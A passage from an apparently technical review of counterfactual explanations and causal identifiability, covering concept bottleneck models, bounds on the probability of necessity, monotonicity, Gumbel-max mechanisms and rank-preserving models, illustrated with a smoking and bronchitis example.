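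For the patient, the ICaCE of changing S from 1 to 0 depends on her U. If she would have had bronchitis anyway, the model's output stays at 0.9 and the effect is 0. If she would have been healthy, the output falls to 0.1 and the effect is −0.8. Under mechanism 1, a third of patients with her history would have had bronchitis anyway, so the average effect is −0.53. Under mechanism 2, it is −0.8. Even complete knowledge of the model does not settle which average is right, because it does not show what her scan would have looked like.

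The name CaCE does not always refer to this quantity. In the hiring experiment, De Felice and colleagues reported a CaCE after changing a concept inside the model rather than producing a new photograph, so their result describes the model's reasoning.

### The smallest change that gives another label

In all the questions so far, the user chooses a change and wants to know the result. A counterfactual explanation works in the opposite direction, starting from the desired result and looking for a change that would produce it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed these explanations for automated decisions, in response to the debate over whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation. They wanted to help people contest a decision or learn what would have to change for a better one, without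 having to explain the internal logic of the system. In the usual formulation, the task is to find the input x′ closest to the actual input x for which the model gives a different label:

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to m(x′) ≠ m(x)

Someone who wants a specific label y′ can require m(x′) = y′ instead.

Wachter and colleagues describe such an explanation as the smallest change to the world that would lead to a desirable outcome. But the formula contains only the model and a measure of distance. It doesn't describe how one thing in the world affects another, so x′ may be something that could not have happened to the person.

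The closest image with a different label may differ from the original by tiny changes to thousands of pixels, which mean nothing to a radiologist. A search over concepts might instead return "the same knee without the narrowed joint space".

### Counterfactual concept bottleneck models

Dominici and colleagues built a counterfactual concept bottleneck model (CF-CBM) that produces explanations of this kind without a separate search for each case. It makes two passes through the same concept predictor and label predictor.

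In the first pass, an encoder maps the input x to a normal distribution over a vector z. The concept predictor maps a sample of z to concepts c, and the label predictor maps c to a label y. In the second pass, another network takes z, c, y and the user's desired label y′, and outputs a distribution over a second vector, z′. The same two predictors then map a sample of z′ to new concepts c′ and a new label.

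The model includes the lists z and z′ because concepts depend on one another. With 118 yes-or-no attributes, as in the bird data, there are too many combinations to assign a probability to each, and treating the attributes as independent would produce implausible birds. The model treats the concepts as independent only once z is fixed, so attributes that usually occur together can still appear together.

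Training maximises the following sum, in which each λ is an adjustable weight:

λ₁ E[log P(c | z)] + log P(y | c) + λ₃ E[log P(y′ | c′)]

− λ₂ KL[q(z | x) ‖ P(z)] − λ₄ KL[q(z′ | z, c, y, y′) ‖ P(z′ | z, c, y)]

− λ₅ KL[q(z | x) ‖ q(z′ | z, c, y, y′)] − λ₆ KL[P(z) ‖ P(z′ | z, c, y)]

KL[q ‖ p] measures how far the distribution q departs from p and is 0 when they are equal. The q terms are the distributions that the networks infer for z and z′. P(z) and P(z′ | z, c, y) are the priors, meaning the model's distributions before it conditions on the input or the requested label.

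The top line rewards the model for predicting the true concepts and the true label, and for finding a c′ that its label predictor assigns to y′. The middle line keeps the inferred distributions near their priors, which makes them easy to sample from. The bottom line pulls z′ towards z, so the new concepts resemble the old ones. For each training example, y′ is a label drawn at random, as if a user had requested it.

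The training data contains true values for c and y but none for c′, so nothing in the objective compares c′ with what would have happened to anyone. The method also differs from abduction, action and prediction, in which the mechanisms determine what else changes. A CF-CBM changes whatever concepts it needs to reach the requested label, but aims to change only a few.

Given an input and a desired label, the trained model can return the most probable set of new concepts or sample several alternatives. Dominici and colleagues illustrate this with a knee X-ray that shows both bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, which the model classifies as grade 2 arthritis. Removing the bone spurs leaves the prediction at grade 2. When the user requests grade 1, the model returns a knee with bone spurs but no narrowing. For the patient with bronchitis, a request for "not short of breath" would return a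 smoker without bronchitis.

### Measuring counterfactual explanations

Several properties make an explanation of this kind useful, and they can conflict. Dominici and colleagues measured five of them:

- Validity is the share of generated concept lists to which the model assigns the requested label.
- Proximity is how close the generated lists are to examples in the training data. Despite the name, it does not measure closeness to the original case.
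- Sparsity is the average number of concepts that change. They report how far this average is from an ideal value, found by searching the data for the nearest real concept list with the requested label.
- Plausibility is the overlap between generated concept lists and real ones, calculated as intersection over union.
- Variability is the number of different lists the model generates, divided by the number of different lists in the training data.

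The sparsity score compares two averages, so explanations that change too many concepts can cancel out others that change too few.

They tested the model on simple shapes, on pairs of handwritten digits whose label is their sum, and on birds. Average validity was 98.5%, against 94.3% for the best of four existing methods, which they had adapted to search over a CBM's concepts. On the shapes, the CF-CBM and three of the four existing methods reached 100%, so the gap came from the digits (96.4% against 89.9%) and the birds (99.0% against 93.1%). The methods differed more in speed. A CF-CBM generated counterfactuals for the birds in a few seconds, while two of the older methods, which search step by step, took up to several hours.

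Learning to generate counterfactuals also changed how the model classified images. In a version of the shapes data, the task was to detect a square or a heart, and colour was a misleading clue. Objects were green in 85% of the images that contained one of these shapes, and red or blue in 85% of the others. When Dominici and colleagues trained a standard CBM and added a counterfactual generator afterwards, the CaCE of colour was 0.17, about the same as for the individual shapes. When they trained the two together, the CaCE of colour fell to 0.02, and the values for the three shapes rose from 0.13–0.16 to 0.18–0.32. They attribute this to the generator being rewarded for changing few concepts, which pushes the label predictor to rely on the decisive ones.

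That is a real improvement in the label predictor, but they measured it by changing the colour concept in the bottleneck without changing the image. If the encoder had learned to see hearts more readily in green objects, repainting an object could still change the prediction through the shape concepts. CaCE as defined by Goyal and colleagues would detect this effect because it is computed on repainted images.

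### Why validity is not evidence about the world

A validity of 98.5% means that the model's label predictor assigns the requested label to the new concepts in 98.5% of cases. The same predictor helped to train the generator, which was rewarded for producing concepts that received the requested label. The test does not check the new concepts against real patients or birds, or against a doctor's judgment.

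The coloured digits show that a counterfactual can be valid for the model but false about the world. Suppose a model relies on colour so heavily that changing a green 7 to red makes it predict "even". The change is valid because the model gives the requested label, and it is as sparse as possible because only one concept differs. It is also plausible if a few odd digits in the training data were red. But a red 7 is still odd, so the explanation is an accurate and useful description of a fault in the model.

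A method can achieve high validity while ignoring the individual case. A program that stored one typical list of concepts for each label, and returned it whenever someone requested that label, could score 100%. Measuring sparsity and variability would reveal this, but these metrics also compare generated lists with the model's predictions or with the data, neither of which shows what would have happened to a particular person.

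Many users do want this kind of answer. Someone whose loan application was rejected by a model wants to know what would make that model accept it. The model makes the decision, so the answer should come from its label predictor, even if that predictor is wrong about who repays loans. Wachter and colleagues aim, among other things, to tell people what would need to change under the current decision-making model. Dominici and colleagues give the example of an applicant who learns that she should save 10% more each month.

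This reply is convincing for the decision itself but weaker as advice, because the applicant has to make the changes in the world, where changing one concept may change others. She might save more by taking a second job, which would also alter her recorded employment and working hours. Whether she ends up with the concepts in the explanation depends on causes that the explanation leaves out. The patient with bronchitis wants to breathe more easily, not to change the model's output, and changing B to 0 in a list of concepts gives her no way to do that.

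A CF-CBM can also be used when the requested label is already known to be correct. A doctor may recognise a disease more easily than the genetic pathways behind it, and can enter the diagnosis so that the model proposes better values for the concepts. Dominici and colleagues tested this by flipping some predicted concepts at random and then supplying the true label. The proposed concepts were more accurate than those from older methods, by up to 78 percentage points. The procedure is the same as for a counterfactual question, but here it is used to correct errors, like fixing a misread smoking status.

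### Showing where the change would be

A list of concepts doesn't show where each one appears in the image. If a photograph contains two birds, "yellow wing" could apply to either. *Spatial Compositional Counterfactuals in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) addresses this with the Would-Have-Expected Concept Bottleneck Model (WHE-CBM), which maps where each concept occurs. The user picks an object and a desired label. An editor network then raises or lowers the scores for a few concepts at particular places, so the explanation shows what would have to change, by how much and where. In tests, WHE-CBM's counterfactuals had higher validity and changed less than CF-CBM's, and in scenes with several objects they left the unselected objects unchanged.

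*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) goes further and produces an edited image. Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise, and earlier methods guided them with a separate classifier that had to work on very noisy pictures. The new method builds the classifier into the generator through a concept bottleneck. It still seeks the smallest change that flips the prediction. A realistic edited scan of the patient, with the inflammation gone, would show lungs that the model classifies as healthy. A reader could easily mistake it for a picture of the lungs she would have had as a non-smoker, but under mechanism 1 those lungs would still have been inflamed in one case out of three.

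## What can data settle when concepts are categories?

Concepts are usually categories, often with only yes or no as values, like the 112 attributes in the bird data. We can infer little about the underlying noise from a category, which is why mechanisms 1 and 2 could lead to different answers for the patient. Data on smoking and bronchitis are consistent with both answers, but they rule out most others.

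### Four types of patient

With a yes-or-no cause and a yes-or-no effect, the noise can make only four kinds of difference. Let a be the share of people who would have bronchitis whether or not they smoked. Because 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers are ill, and U is independent of smoking, a determines the other three shares:

| Type of patient | If they smoke | If they do not | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
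| Ill either way | ill | ill | a |
| Harmed by smoking | ill | healthy | 0.6 − a |
| Protected by smoking | healthy | ill | 0.2 − a |
| Healthy either way | healthy | healthy | 0.2 + a |

The share a is the probability that a person would have bronchitis both with and without smoking. No share can be negative, so a lies between 0 and 0.2. A smoker with bronchitis either would have been ill anyway or is ill only because she smokes, and these two types together make up 0.6 of the population. The probability that she would have been ill had she not smoked is therefore a/0.6, between 0 and 1/3. Mechanism 1 sets a to 0.2 and mechanism 2 sets it to 0.

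The same method works for larger systems. Bellot (2026) explains in *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* that the noise of each discrete variable can be replaced with a list of every possible way the variable can respond to its causes. The list grows quickly. A yes-or-no concept with three yes-or-no causes has 2⁸ = 256 possible responses, because its causes can take eight combinations of values and it can respond to each in two ways.

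### Identifiable queries and bounds

A query is identifiable if every SCM that reproduces the data and satisfies the stated assumptions gives it the same answer. Let Q(M) be the answer that model M gives, P the distribution of the data, and 𝒜 the set of models that satisfy the assumptions. Then Q is identifiable if

Q(M₁) = Q(M₂) for all M₁ and M₂ in 𝒜 that reproduce P.

The definition applies to one query at a time. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) uses a stricter version for learned models, requiring all models that fit the data to agree on every counterfactual query.

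When the models give different answers, the lowest and highest form bounds. Rossetto and Antonucci (2026), in *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming*, describe ordinary identifiability as the special case where the two bounds are equal. Bounds are sharp if they cannot be narrowed without more data or stronger assumptions. The range from 0 to 1/3 is sharp because mechanisms 1 and 2 give its two endpoints.

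### The probability of necessity

Lawyers and epidemiologists usually ask the patient's question the other way round: how likely is it that she would have been healthy if she had not smoked? Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define this as the probability of necessity (PN). They also define the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), which is the share of people who would be ill if they smoked and healthy if they did not. In the notation of the example:

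PN = P(B_{S=0} = 0 | S=1, B=1)

PNS = P(B_{S=1} = 1, B_{S=0} = 0)

PN concerns people who smoked and became ill, while PNS concerns the whole population. In the table, PNS is the share harmed by smoking. Write r₁ for the rate of bronchitis among smokers and r₀ for the rate among non-smokers. If nothing affects both smoking and bronchitis, Tian and Pearl's bounds are:

max(0, r₁ − r₀) ≤ PNS ≤ min(r₁, 1 − r₀)

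With r₁ = 0.6 and r₀ = 0.2, PNS lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Dividing by r₁ gives a PN between 2/3 and 1, which matches the range of 0 to 1/3 for her chance of having been ill anyway.

The lower bound on PN equals 1 − r₀/r₁. It exceeds one half when smokers get the disease at more than twice the rate of non-smokers. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used this doubling as a test of legal responsibility. They call the practice conservative because the true probability may be well above the lower bound.

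If dusty work leads people to smoke and also harms their lungs, a survey alone gives much wider bounds. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) gives bounds on PNS of 0 and P(S=1, B=1) + P(S=0, B=0) for this case. PNS reaches the upper bound if every ill smoker and every healthy non-smoker is someone whom smoking harms. If half the population smokes, the upper bound is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and PN could be anything from 0 to 1. A trial alone would not narrow PN either, since people who choose to smoke may differ from people assigned to smoke in a trial.

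Combining a survey with a trial can do much better. In an invented lawsuit, Tian and Pearl consider a man who chose to take a drug and died. In a trial, 1.6% of patients given the drug died, against 1.4% of those not given it. In a survey in which half the patients had chosen the drug, 0.2% of users and 2.8% of non-users died. Together, these figures show that the man would have survived without the drug, although the trial alone suggests it made little difference. Non-users who died make up 1.4% of all patients in the survey (half of 2.8%), and the trial shows that only 1.4% of all patients would die without the drug. Those non-users account for all of these deaths, so no user would have died without the drug. PN is therefore exactly 1, whatever the mechanism. Tian and Pearl chose the numbers to produce this result, but the example shows that data can sometimes settle a counterfactual question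 completely.

### What would support or refute monotonicity?

If smoking never prevents bronchitis, as monotonicity requires, the protected share, 0.2 − a, is 0, so a is 0.2. PNS is then 0.4, PN is 2/3, and the patient's chance of having been ill anyway is exactly 1/3. Mechanism 1 gives the same answer, but here it follows from the assumption and the two rates, without a full description of the mechanism.

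Tian and Pearl give a test that can refute monotonicity. If smoking never prevents bronchitis, making everyone smoke can't reduce the number of cases, and making everyone stop can't increase it:

P(B=1 | do(S=0)) ≤ P(B=1) ≤ P(B=1 | do(S=1))

A violation means either that smoking protects some people or that the trial and the survey drew on different populations. Passing the test does not show that smoking protects no one. If half the population smokes, the three numbers are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 even under mechanism 2, in which smoking protects a fifth of the population.

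More detailed data can provide stronger evidence. Suppose that half of all people carry a certain gene, and that a trial reports carriers and non-carriers separately. Either of these results would match the overall rates of 60% and 20%:

| Trial result | Carriers who smoke | Carriers who do not | Non-carriers who smoke | Non-carriers who do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports monotonicity | 100% ill | 40% ill | 20% ill | 0% ill |
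| Refutes monotonicity | 100% ill | 0% ill | 20% ill | 40% ill |

In the top row, smoking protects nobody, because every carrier who smokes is ill and no non-carrier is ill without smoking. Monotonicity therefore follows from the data, and the answer for the patient is 0.4 if she carries the gene and 0 if she doesn't. In the bottom row, smoking halves the illness rate among non-carriers, so it must protect at least a fifth of them.

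Real subgroups are rarely so clear-cut, and most trials are too small to study many of them. The case for monotonicity usually rests on biology, as it does for smoking and bronchitis. That case is weaker for drugs, which often help some patients and harm others.

### More than two categories

With more than two ordered categories, monotonicity may leave part of the answer open. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, give an example with three possible outcomes for a patient:

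| | Bad | Better | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without treatment | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| With treatment | 20% | 20% | 60% |

If an untreated patient's outcome was "better" and nothing is known about the mechanism, the chance that she would have had a bad outcome with treatment could be anything from 0 to 2/3. It is 2/3 if all the patients who would do badly with treatment, 20% of the population, are among the 30% who have the "better" outcome without it.

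If treatment never makes anyone worse, the 20% with a bad outcome under treatment must be the same people who have one without it, so her chance of a bad outcome is 0. Her chance of staying at "better" is 2/3, and her chance of reaching "best" is 1/3.

Monotonicity gives a single answer here only because the share of bad outcomes is the same in both rows. Suppose the shares of "bad", "better" and "best" outcomes were 40%, 40% and 20% without treatment, and 20%, 40% and 40% with it. Treatment might move half of the "bad" group to "best" and leave the "better" group alone. Or it might move half of the "bad" group to "better" and half of the "better" group to "best". A patient in the "better" group would have a 0% chance of improving in the first case and a 50% chance in the second. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) derives sharp bounds for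 ordered outcomes of this kind, and it too needs an assumption beyond monotonicity to get a single number.

Many concepts have no natural order at all, such as the colour of a wing or the type of a cell. Oberst and Sontag proposed a condition for these cases, called counterfactual stability. Let p_k be the probability of category k under the actual circumstances and q_k its probability under the supposed ones. If category i occurred, then a different category j could have occurred instead only if its probability grew by a larger factor:

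q_j / p_j > q_i / p_i

A four-category example motivates stability. An action leaves the probability of category 2 at 0.25 and lowers that of category 3 from 0.3 to 0.25. A mechanism can fit these probabilities and turn an observed 2 into a 3, even though 3 has become less likely and 2 has not. Stability rules out such a mechanism. With only two categories, stability implies monotonicity in the direction of the average effect, so it gives 1/3 in the smoking example.

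### The Gumbel-max mechanism

Stability alone does not always give a single answer, so Oberst and Sontag also proposed a specific mechanism that satisfies it, the Gumbel-max SCM. Each category gets a score, which is the logarithm of its probability plus its own random noise, and the category with the highest score occurs:

Y := argmax_k [log P(Y=k | causes of Y) + g_k]

The g_k are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution. Each can be computed as −log(−log u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With this noise, each category is selected with exactly its own probability.

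A counterfactual answer comes from the usual three steps. For abduction, draw many sets of noise values and keep those in which the observed category wins. For action, replace the probabilities with those under the supposed circumstances. For prediction, add the noise values that were kept and see which category wins now. Here is one set of noise values for the patient whose outcome was "better" without treatment:

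| | Bad | Better | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Score without treatment | −1.31 | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| Score with treatment | −1.31 | −0.61 | −0.41 |

In this draw, the outcome is "better" without treatment and "best" with it, so the treatment would have helped her. With noise values of 1.2, 1.0 and −0.2, the outcome would still be "better" without treatment, but it would be "bad" with it.

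The noise stays fixed, so a category's score changes only by log(q_k / p_k). One category can overtake another only if its ratio q_k / p_k is larger, which makes the mechanism stable.

*Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) derives a formula for how often the same category wins both times. Applied to the patient, it gives the third row below. The other rows follow from the shares in each category.

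| Assumption | Bad with treatment | Better | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 2/3 | 0 to 2/3 | 0 to 1 |
| Stability | 0 to 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 to 1/3 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Monotonicity | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

### Why Gumbel-max is an assumption

All four rows are consistent with the same data. Oberst and Sontag say that data cannot distinguish the Gumbel-max mechanism from any other that reproduces the same probabilities. The 6% chance of a bad outcome under Gumbel-max comes from the choice of mechanism, so collecting data from more patients would not make it more reliable.

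Haugh and Singal object to stability itself. In their example, a doctor may know that the treatment never harms anyone, yet stability allows a patient to go from "better" to "bad" because the probability of "better" fell while that of "bad" stayed the same. Stability can also exclude outcomes that do occur. In the invented disease with resistant patients, the drug lowers survival overall but saves a few people, whereas stability would imply that it saves nobody.

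They also object to picking one stable mechanism when there are others. Oberst and Sontag had left open whether Gumbel-max was the only stable mechanism for more than two categories. Haugh and Singal showed that it isn't by computing bounds over all stable mechanisms and finding that the lower and upper bounds differ. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024), which uses Gumbel-max to generate the text a language model would have produced under an intervention, acknowledges that other mechanisms exist and defends Gumbel-max as simple and well understood. It also shows that Gumbel-max is the only choice if each category's score is a fixed part plus independent noise, but that condition is another assumption about the mechanism. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) also adopts Gumbel-max for discrete variables, citing its desirable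 properties.

Lorberbom and colleagues openly treat the mechanism as a choice. They built a family of mechanisms that includes Gumbel-max and trained its members to meet a chosen goal, such as estimating a treatment's average effect with as little random error as possible. They also proved that Gumbel-max does not keep outcomes the same as often as a mechanism can. In the three-category example, it leaves 88% of patients with the same outcome, while the monotone mechanism leaves 90%. Choosing a mechanism this way makes sense when the aim is an average effect, since every mechanism in the family gives the same average, but it gives no reason to believe the answer for one patient.

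Vlontzos, Kainz and Gilligan-Lee (2021), in *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks*, trained neural networks under a monotonicity constraint for categories that have an order. They tested the method on German credit data, asking whether people rated a bad risk would have been rated a good one with a different account status. The network often gave a better account status a lower chance of success than a worse one until the constraint was added, after which its answers agreed with common sense. That agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because the constraint was meant to produce it. Vlontzos and colleagues left it to the analyst to judge whether monotonicity is reasonable in a given field.

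### When are bounds narrow enough to act on?

Bounds are narrow enough when every value between them would lead to the same decision. A court that asks whether smoking more likely than not caused the patient's bronchitis can answer yes, because PN is at least 2/3 under every mechanism that fits the data. If the court required 90% certainty, it could not decide from the same bounds.

The width of the bounds depends on how common the outcome is. If only 2% of non-smokers had bronchitis, the patient's chance of having been ill anyway would be at most 0.02/0.6, or about 3%, and assuming monotonicity would make little difference. If half of smokers and half of non-smokers were ill, the bounds would run from 0 to 1. All these figures assume that the rates are known exactly. With a small sample, uncertainty about the rates widens the range further.

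Haugh and Singal computed bounds for a more realistic problem, in which an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for breast cancer screening and the patient later dies of the disease. They bounded the probability that she would have survived with regular scans, taking the probabilities of progression, detection and recovery as known and searching over the mechanisms that fit them. For a patient who had one negative scan and then none until her death, the probability of survival was above 0.85. The bounds were about 10 percentage points apart with no further assumptions, 5 with stability and 1 with monotonicity, and even the widest would be enough for a court.

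For another patient, doctors found the cancer and began treatment shortly before she died. Her death despite treatment suggested an aggressive cancer that earlier scans might not have helped to cure. Without assuming stability or monotonicity, the lower bound was close to 0 and the range was wide, so the verdict would depend on such an assumption. An estimate that skipped abduction ignored the differences between the two patients and put the chance of survival close to 1 for both.

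Recent work makes such bounds easier to compute. Rossetto and Antonucci's method requires no causal graph, only the order of causes that the question implies. For example, asking how bronchitis would respond to smoking presupposes that smoking comes first. They compute the bounds by linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear constraints. A graph usually gives narrower bounds because it adds information about which variables are independent, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses incomplete graphs to narrow them. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) extends Tian and Pearl's bounds to variables with more than two values. According to *A Counterfactual Analysis of the Dishonest Casino* (2024), monotonicity and stability are easy to add as linear constraints and often tighten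 the bounds considerably.

Bellot shows when a single linear program is enough to compute sharp bounds for graphs with a limited number of hidden common causes, and provides software to do so. In one example, three yes-or-no variables form a chain, such as smoking, bronchitis and shortness of breath, and hidden factors affect each neighbouring pair. The PNS of the first variable for the last lies between 0 and 0.60. Assuming that the first never prevents the second lowers the upper bound to 0.45. The lower bound stays at 0, so even with the graph and this assumption, the data don't show that the first variable ever affects the last.

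## What can data settle when variables are continuous?

Knowing that a smoker has bronchitis leaves every value of U from 0 to 0.6 possible. A continuous measurement can narrow this to a single value. Let L be the amount of air, in litres, that a patient can blow out in one second, a standard test of lung function. Suppose that only smoking and a noise variable U affect it:

L := f(S, U)

The mechanism is invertible, or bijective, if for each value of S it matches every noise value with exactly one measurement and vice versa. Abduction then runs the mechanism backwards to find the noise value, u = f⁻¹(s, l). Prediction runs it forwards with the same u and the other value of S, which gives a number instead of a probability.

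For example, let U follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independent of smoking, and let:

- L = 3.0 + 0.5 U for smokers;
- L = 3.5 + 0.4 U for non-smokers.

A smoker who blows out 2.5 litres must have U = −1. If she had never smoked, she would have blown out 3.5 − 0.4 = 3.1 litres. Her loss of 0.6 litres is larger than the average loss of 0.5.

*Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) studies such mechanisms in general. The class includes several common statistical models, such as those that add noise to the effect of the causes and those in which the causes also scale the noise, as smoking does here.

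Invertibility is a strong assumption about patients because it requires one number to represent everything except smoking that affects a patient's result. Of two smokers who both blow out 2.5 litres, one may have been born with small lungs that tolerate smoke well, and the other with large lungs that smoke has badly damaged. Their results would have differed without smoking, so no invertible mechanism with a single noise value can be right about both. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that counterfactuals are not identifiable in general when the noise has several dimensions. They propose estimating how wrong a learned model's answers could be, so that users can decide whether the possible error is acceptable.

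### Two invertible models with the same data

Even with a single noise value, invertibility does not settle the answer. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues give an example in which the cause S is a coin flip and U is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. When S=1, the outcome V equals U. When S=0, V equals U − 1 in one model and −U in the other. In both models, V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 when S=1 and between −1 and 0 when S=0, so the two models fit survey and trial data equally well.

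Suppose we observe V = 0.3 with S = 1. Both models give U = 0.3. If S had been 0, V would have been −0.7 under one model and −0.3 under the other.

A different mechanism can also produce the same lung-test data. If L = 3.5 − 0.4 U for non-smokers, the smoker with 2.5 litres would have blown out 3.9 litres instead of 3.1. Under this mechanism, the people with the weakest lungs as smokers would have had the strongest lungs as non-smokers. Mechanism 2 reverses the order of patients in the same way.

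Two models can infer different noise values and still give the same counterfactuals. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, compare V = S + U with V = S + 1 − U. After observing V = 0.8 with S=0, one model infers U = 0.8 and the other U = 0.2, but both predict V = 1.8 for S=1. The models differ only in how they label the noise. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that two invertible models agree on all counterfactuals exactly when a single relabelling of the noise, the same for every value of the causes, turns one model into the other. In the coin-flip example, the relabelling changes with S, leaving u unchanged when S=1 and replacing it with 1 − u when S=0.

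### Keeping the same rank

For a single continuous variable, two further conditions make the counterfactual identifiable. The noise must be independent of the causes, and the mechanism must be strictly monotone in the noise, in the same direction for every value of the causes. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove this by tracking a case's rank as the causes change.

Suppose that L rises with U in both groups. A smoker measures at most l exactly when her noise is at most u. The share of smokers who measure at most l is therefore the share of smokers with noise at most u, and because smoking is independent of the noise, this is also the share in the whole population. The same argument applies to non-smokers with the value l′ that corresponds to u. Writing F(l | s) for the share of people in group s who measure at most l:

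F(l′ | S=0) = P(U ≤ u) = F(l | S=1)

The counterfactual is the value with the same rank in the other group:

l′ = F⁻¹(F(l | S=1) | S=0)

A survey can supply everything on the right-hand side of the formula. If L falls as U rises in both groups, everyone's rank in the noise is reversed twice, so the formula is unchanged. A result of 2.5 litres is at about the 16th percentile for smokers, and 3.1 litres is at the 16th percentile for non-smokers.

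"Monotone" here describes the effect of the noise. The theorem requires only that smoking leave the order of people unchanged, not that it harm everyone. A cause that helps some patients and harms others can meet this condition.

Data on smoking and lung function alone cannot test the condition, because for any two continuous distributions, some rank-preserving mechanism fits both. Support for the condition must come from knowledge of the system. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues apply the theorem to video streaming, where the cause is the chosen video quality, the noise is the capacity of the network link, and the outcome is the download speed. A link with more capacity gives a higher speed at any quality, so the condition has a physical basis. The condition is much less certain for lungs, because people differ in how sensitive they are to smoke.

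### When a hidden cause affects both variables

If dusty work affects both smoking and the lungs, a smoker's rank among smokers no longer equals the rank of her noise term in the population. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues give two ways to address this problem.

One theorem uses an instrument, a variable that is independent of the noise and affects the outcome only through the cause. Cigarette prices might be an instrument for smoking if they differ between regions for reasons unrelated to lung health. The mechanism must still be monotone, and prices must change the chance of smoking at every level of the noise. The instrument must also have at least as many values as the cause.

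The other approach measures the confounder itself. If smoking is independent of U among people with the same dust exposure, an invertible mechanism no longer has to be monotone, provided the noise distribution differs enough between exposure groups. Suppose people in dusty jobs have weaker lungs whether or not they smoke. A mechanism that reversed ranks for non-smokers would predict strong lungs for non-smokers in dusty jobs, contrary to the data. The original theorem requires a cause that varies continuously, but Braun, Daoud and Peña (2026), in *Symmetries of Counterfactuals*, prove a version for discrete causes such as smoking. With d outcome measurements, their version needs d + 1 groups whose noise distributions differ sufficiently.

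De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues prove a similar result when the confounder is unmeasured but the cause acts only through a measured intermediate variable.

In the streaming simulator, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues could compare their answers with the true ones. They also measured the error of a standard simulator, which assumes that video quality does not affect download speed. Their squared error was 4% of the standard simulator's when the system chose quality at random, about 10% with either an instrument or a measured confounder, and 6% with both.

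### Several measurements at once

A patient with two test results has no single rank. She may be above average on one test and below average on the other, and different ways of combining the results rank patients differently.

Symmetry in the noise makes counterfactuals even harder to determine from data. If two noise variables follow independent standard bell curves, their joint distribution looks the same after any rotation. Rotating the noise for non-smokers but not for smokers would therefore change a model's counterfactuals without changing how well it fits the data. Braun and colleagues prove that if the outcome has at least two dimensions and a smooth density that is positive everywhere, and no measured variable carries information about the noise, then any possible outcome can be the counterfactual answer in a model that fits the data. For the patient with bronchitis, by contrast,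 the data limited the answer to between 0 and 1/3.

Suppose doctors rescale two lung tests so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among both smokers and non-smokers. The scores follow bell curves, and the two tests are independent among smokers but have a correlation of 0.6 among non-smokers. A smoker scores 1 on both tests. The table shows what she would have scored as a non-smoker under different assumptions, all of which fit the same data.

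| Assumption | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Invertibility alone | any value | any value |
| Triangular and monotone, test 1 first | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Triangular and monotone, test 2 first | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Optimal transport, equal spread in both noise variables | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Optimal transport, double spread in the first noise variable | 1.19 | 1.33 |

### Triangular monotone models

A triangular monotone mechanism takes the measurements in a fixed order. The patient keeps her rank on test 1, so her score stays at 1. On test 2, she keeps her rank among people with the same test 1 score. Smokers who score 1 on test 1 average 0 on test 2, with a standard deviation of 1, so her test 2 score of 1 is one standard deviation above their average. Non-smokers who score 1 on test 1 average 0.6 on test 2, with a standard deviation of 0.8, so the same rank gives her a score of 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4.

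Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, extend this to whole SCMs, in which each variable may be a vector. They call two SCMs exogenously isomorphic if they share a causal order and a relabelling of the noise turns one into the other. The relabelling h must treat each variable's noise separately, carry one noise distribution into the other, and preserve every mechanism whatever the values v of the causes:

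f⁽²⁾(v, h(u)) = f⁽¹⁾(v, u)

Exogenously isomorphic SCMs give the same answer to every counterfactual query, including queries about several variables or several imagined situations at once. These SCMs differ only in how they label the noise values, so the true values can remain unknown.

Chen and Du prove that all triangular monotone SCMs with the same causal order, independent noise variables and the same data distribution are exogenously isomorphic if the distribution has a positive density. A network that meets these conditions will therefore give the right counterfactuals if the true system also meets them.

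For any two distributions with positive densities and a given order of the coordinates, exactly one triangular, increasing map takes the first to the second. A model of this form can therefore fit the data whatever the true mechanism is, so a good fit is no evidence that the true mechanism has this form. The order of the coordinates also matters. Causal knowledge may put smoking before bronchitis, but it does not determine which of two lung tests comes first, and the table shows that this choice changes the answer.

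### Optimal transport

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues avoid choosing an order. They assume that each mechanism is an optimal transport map. Many maps can turn the noise distribution into the distribution of outcomes for given causes, and this one moves points the least, measured by the average squared distance. A theorem by the mathematician Yann Brenier guarantees, under fairly general conditions, that there is exactly one such map T. It is monotone in a sense that makes sense for vectors:

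(T(u₁) − T(u₂)) · (u₁ − u₂) ≥ 0

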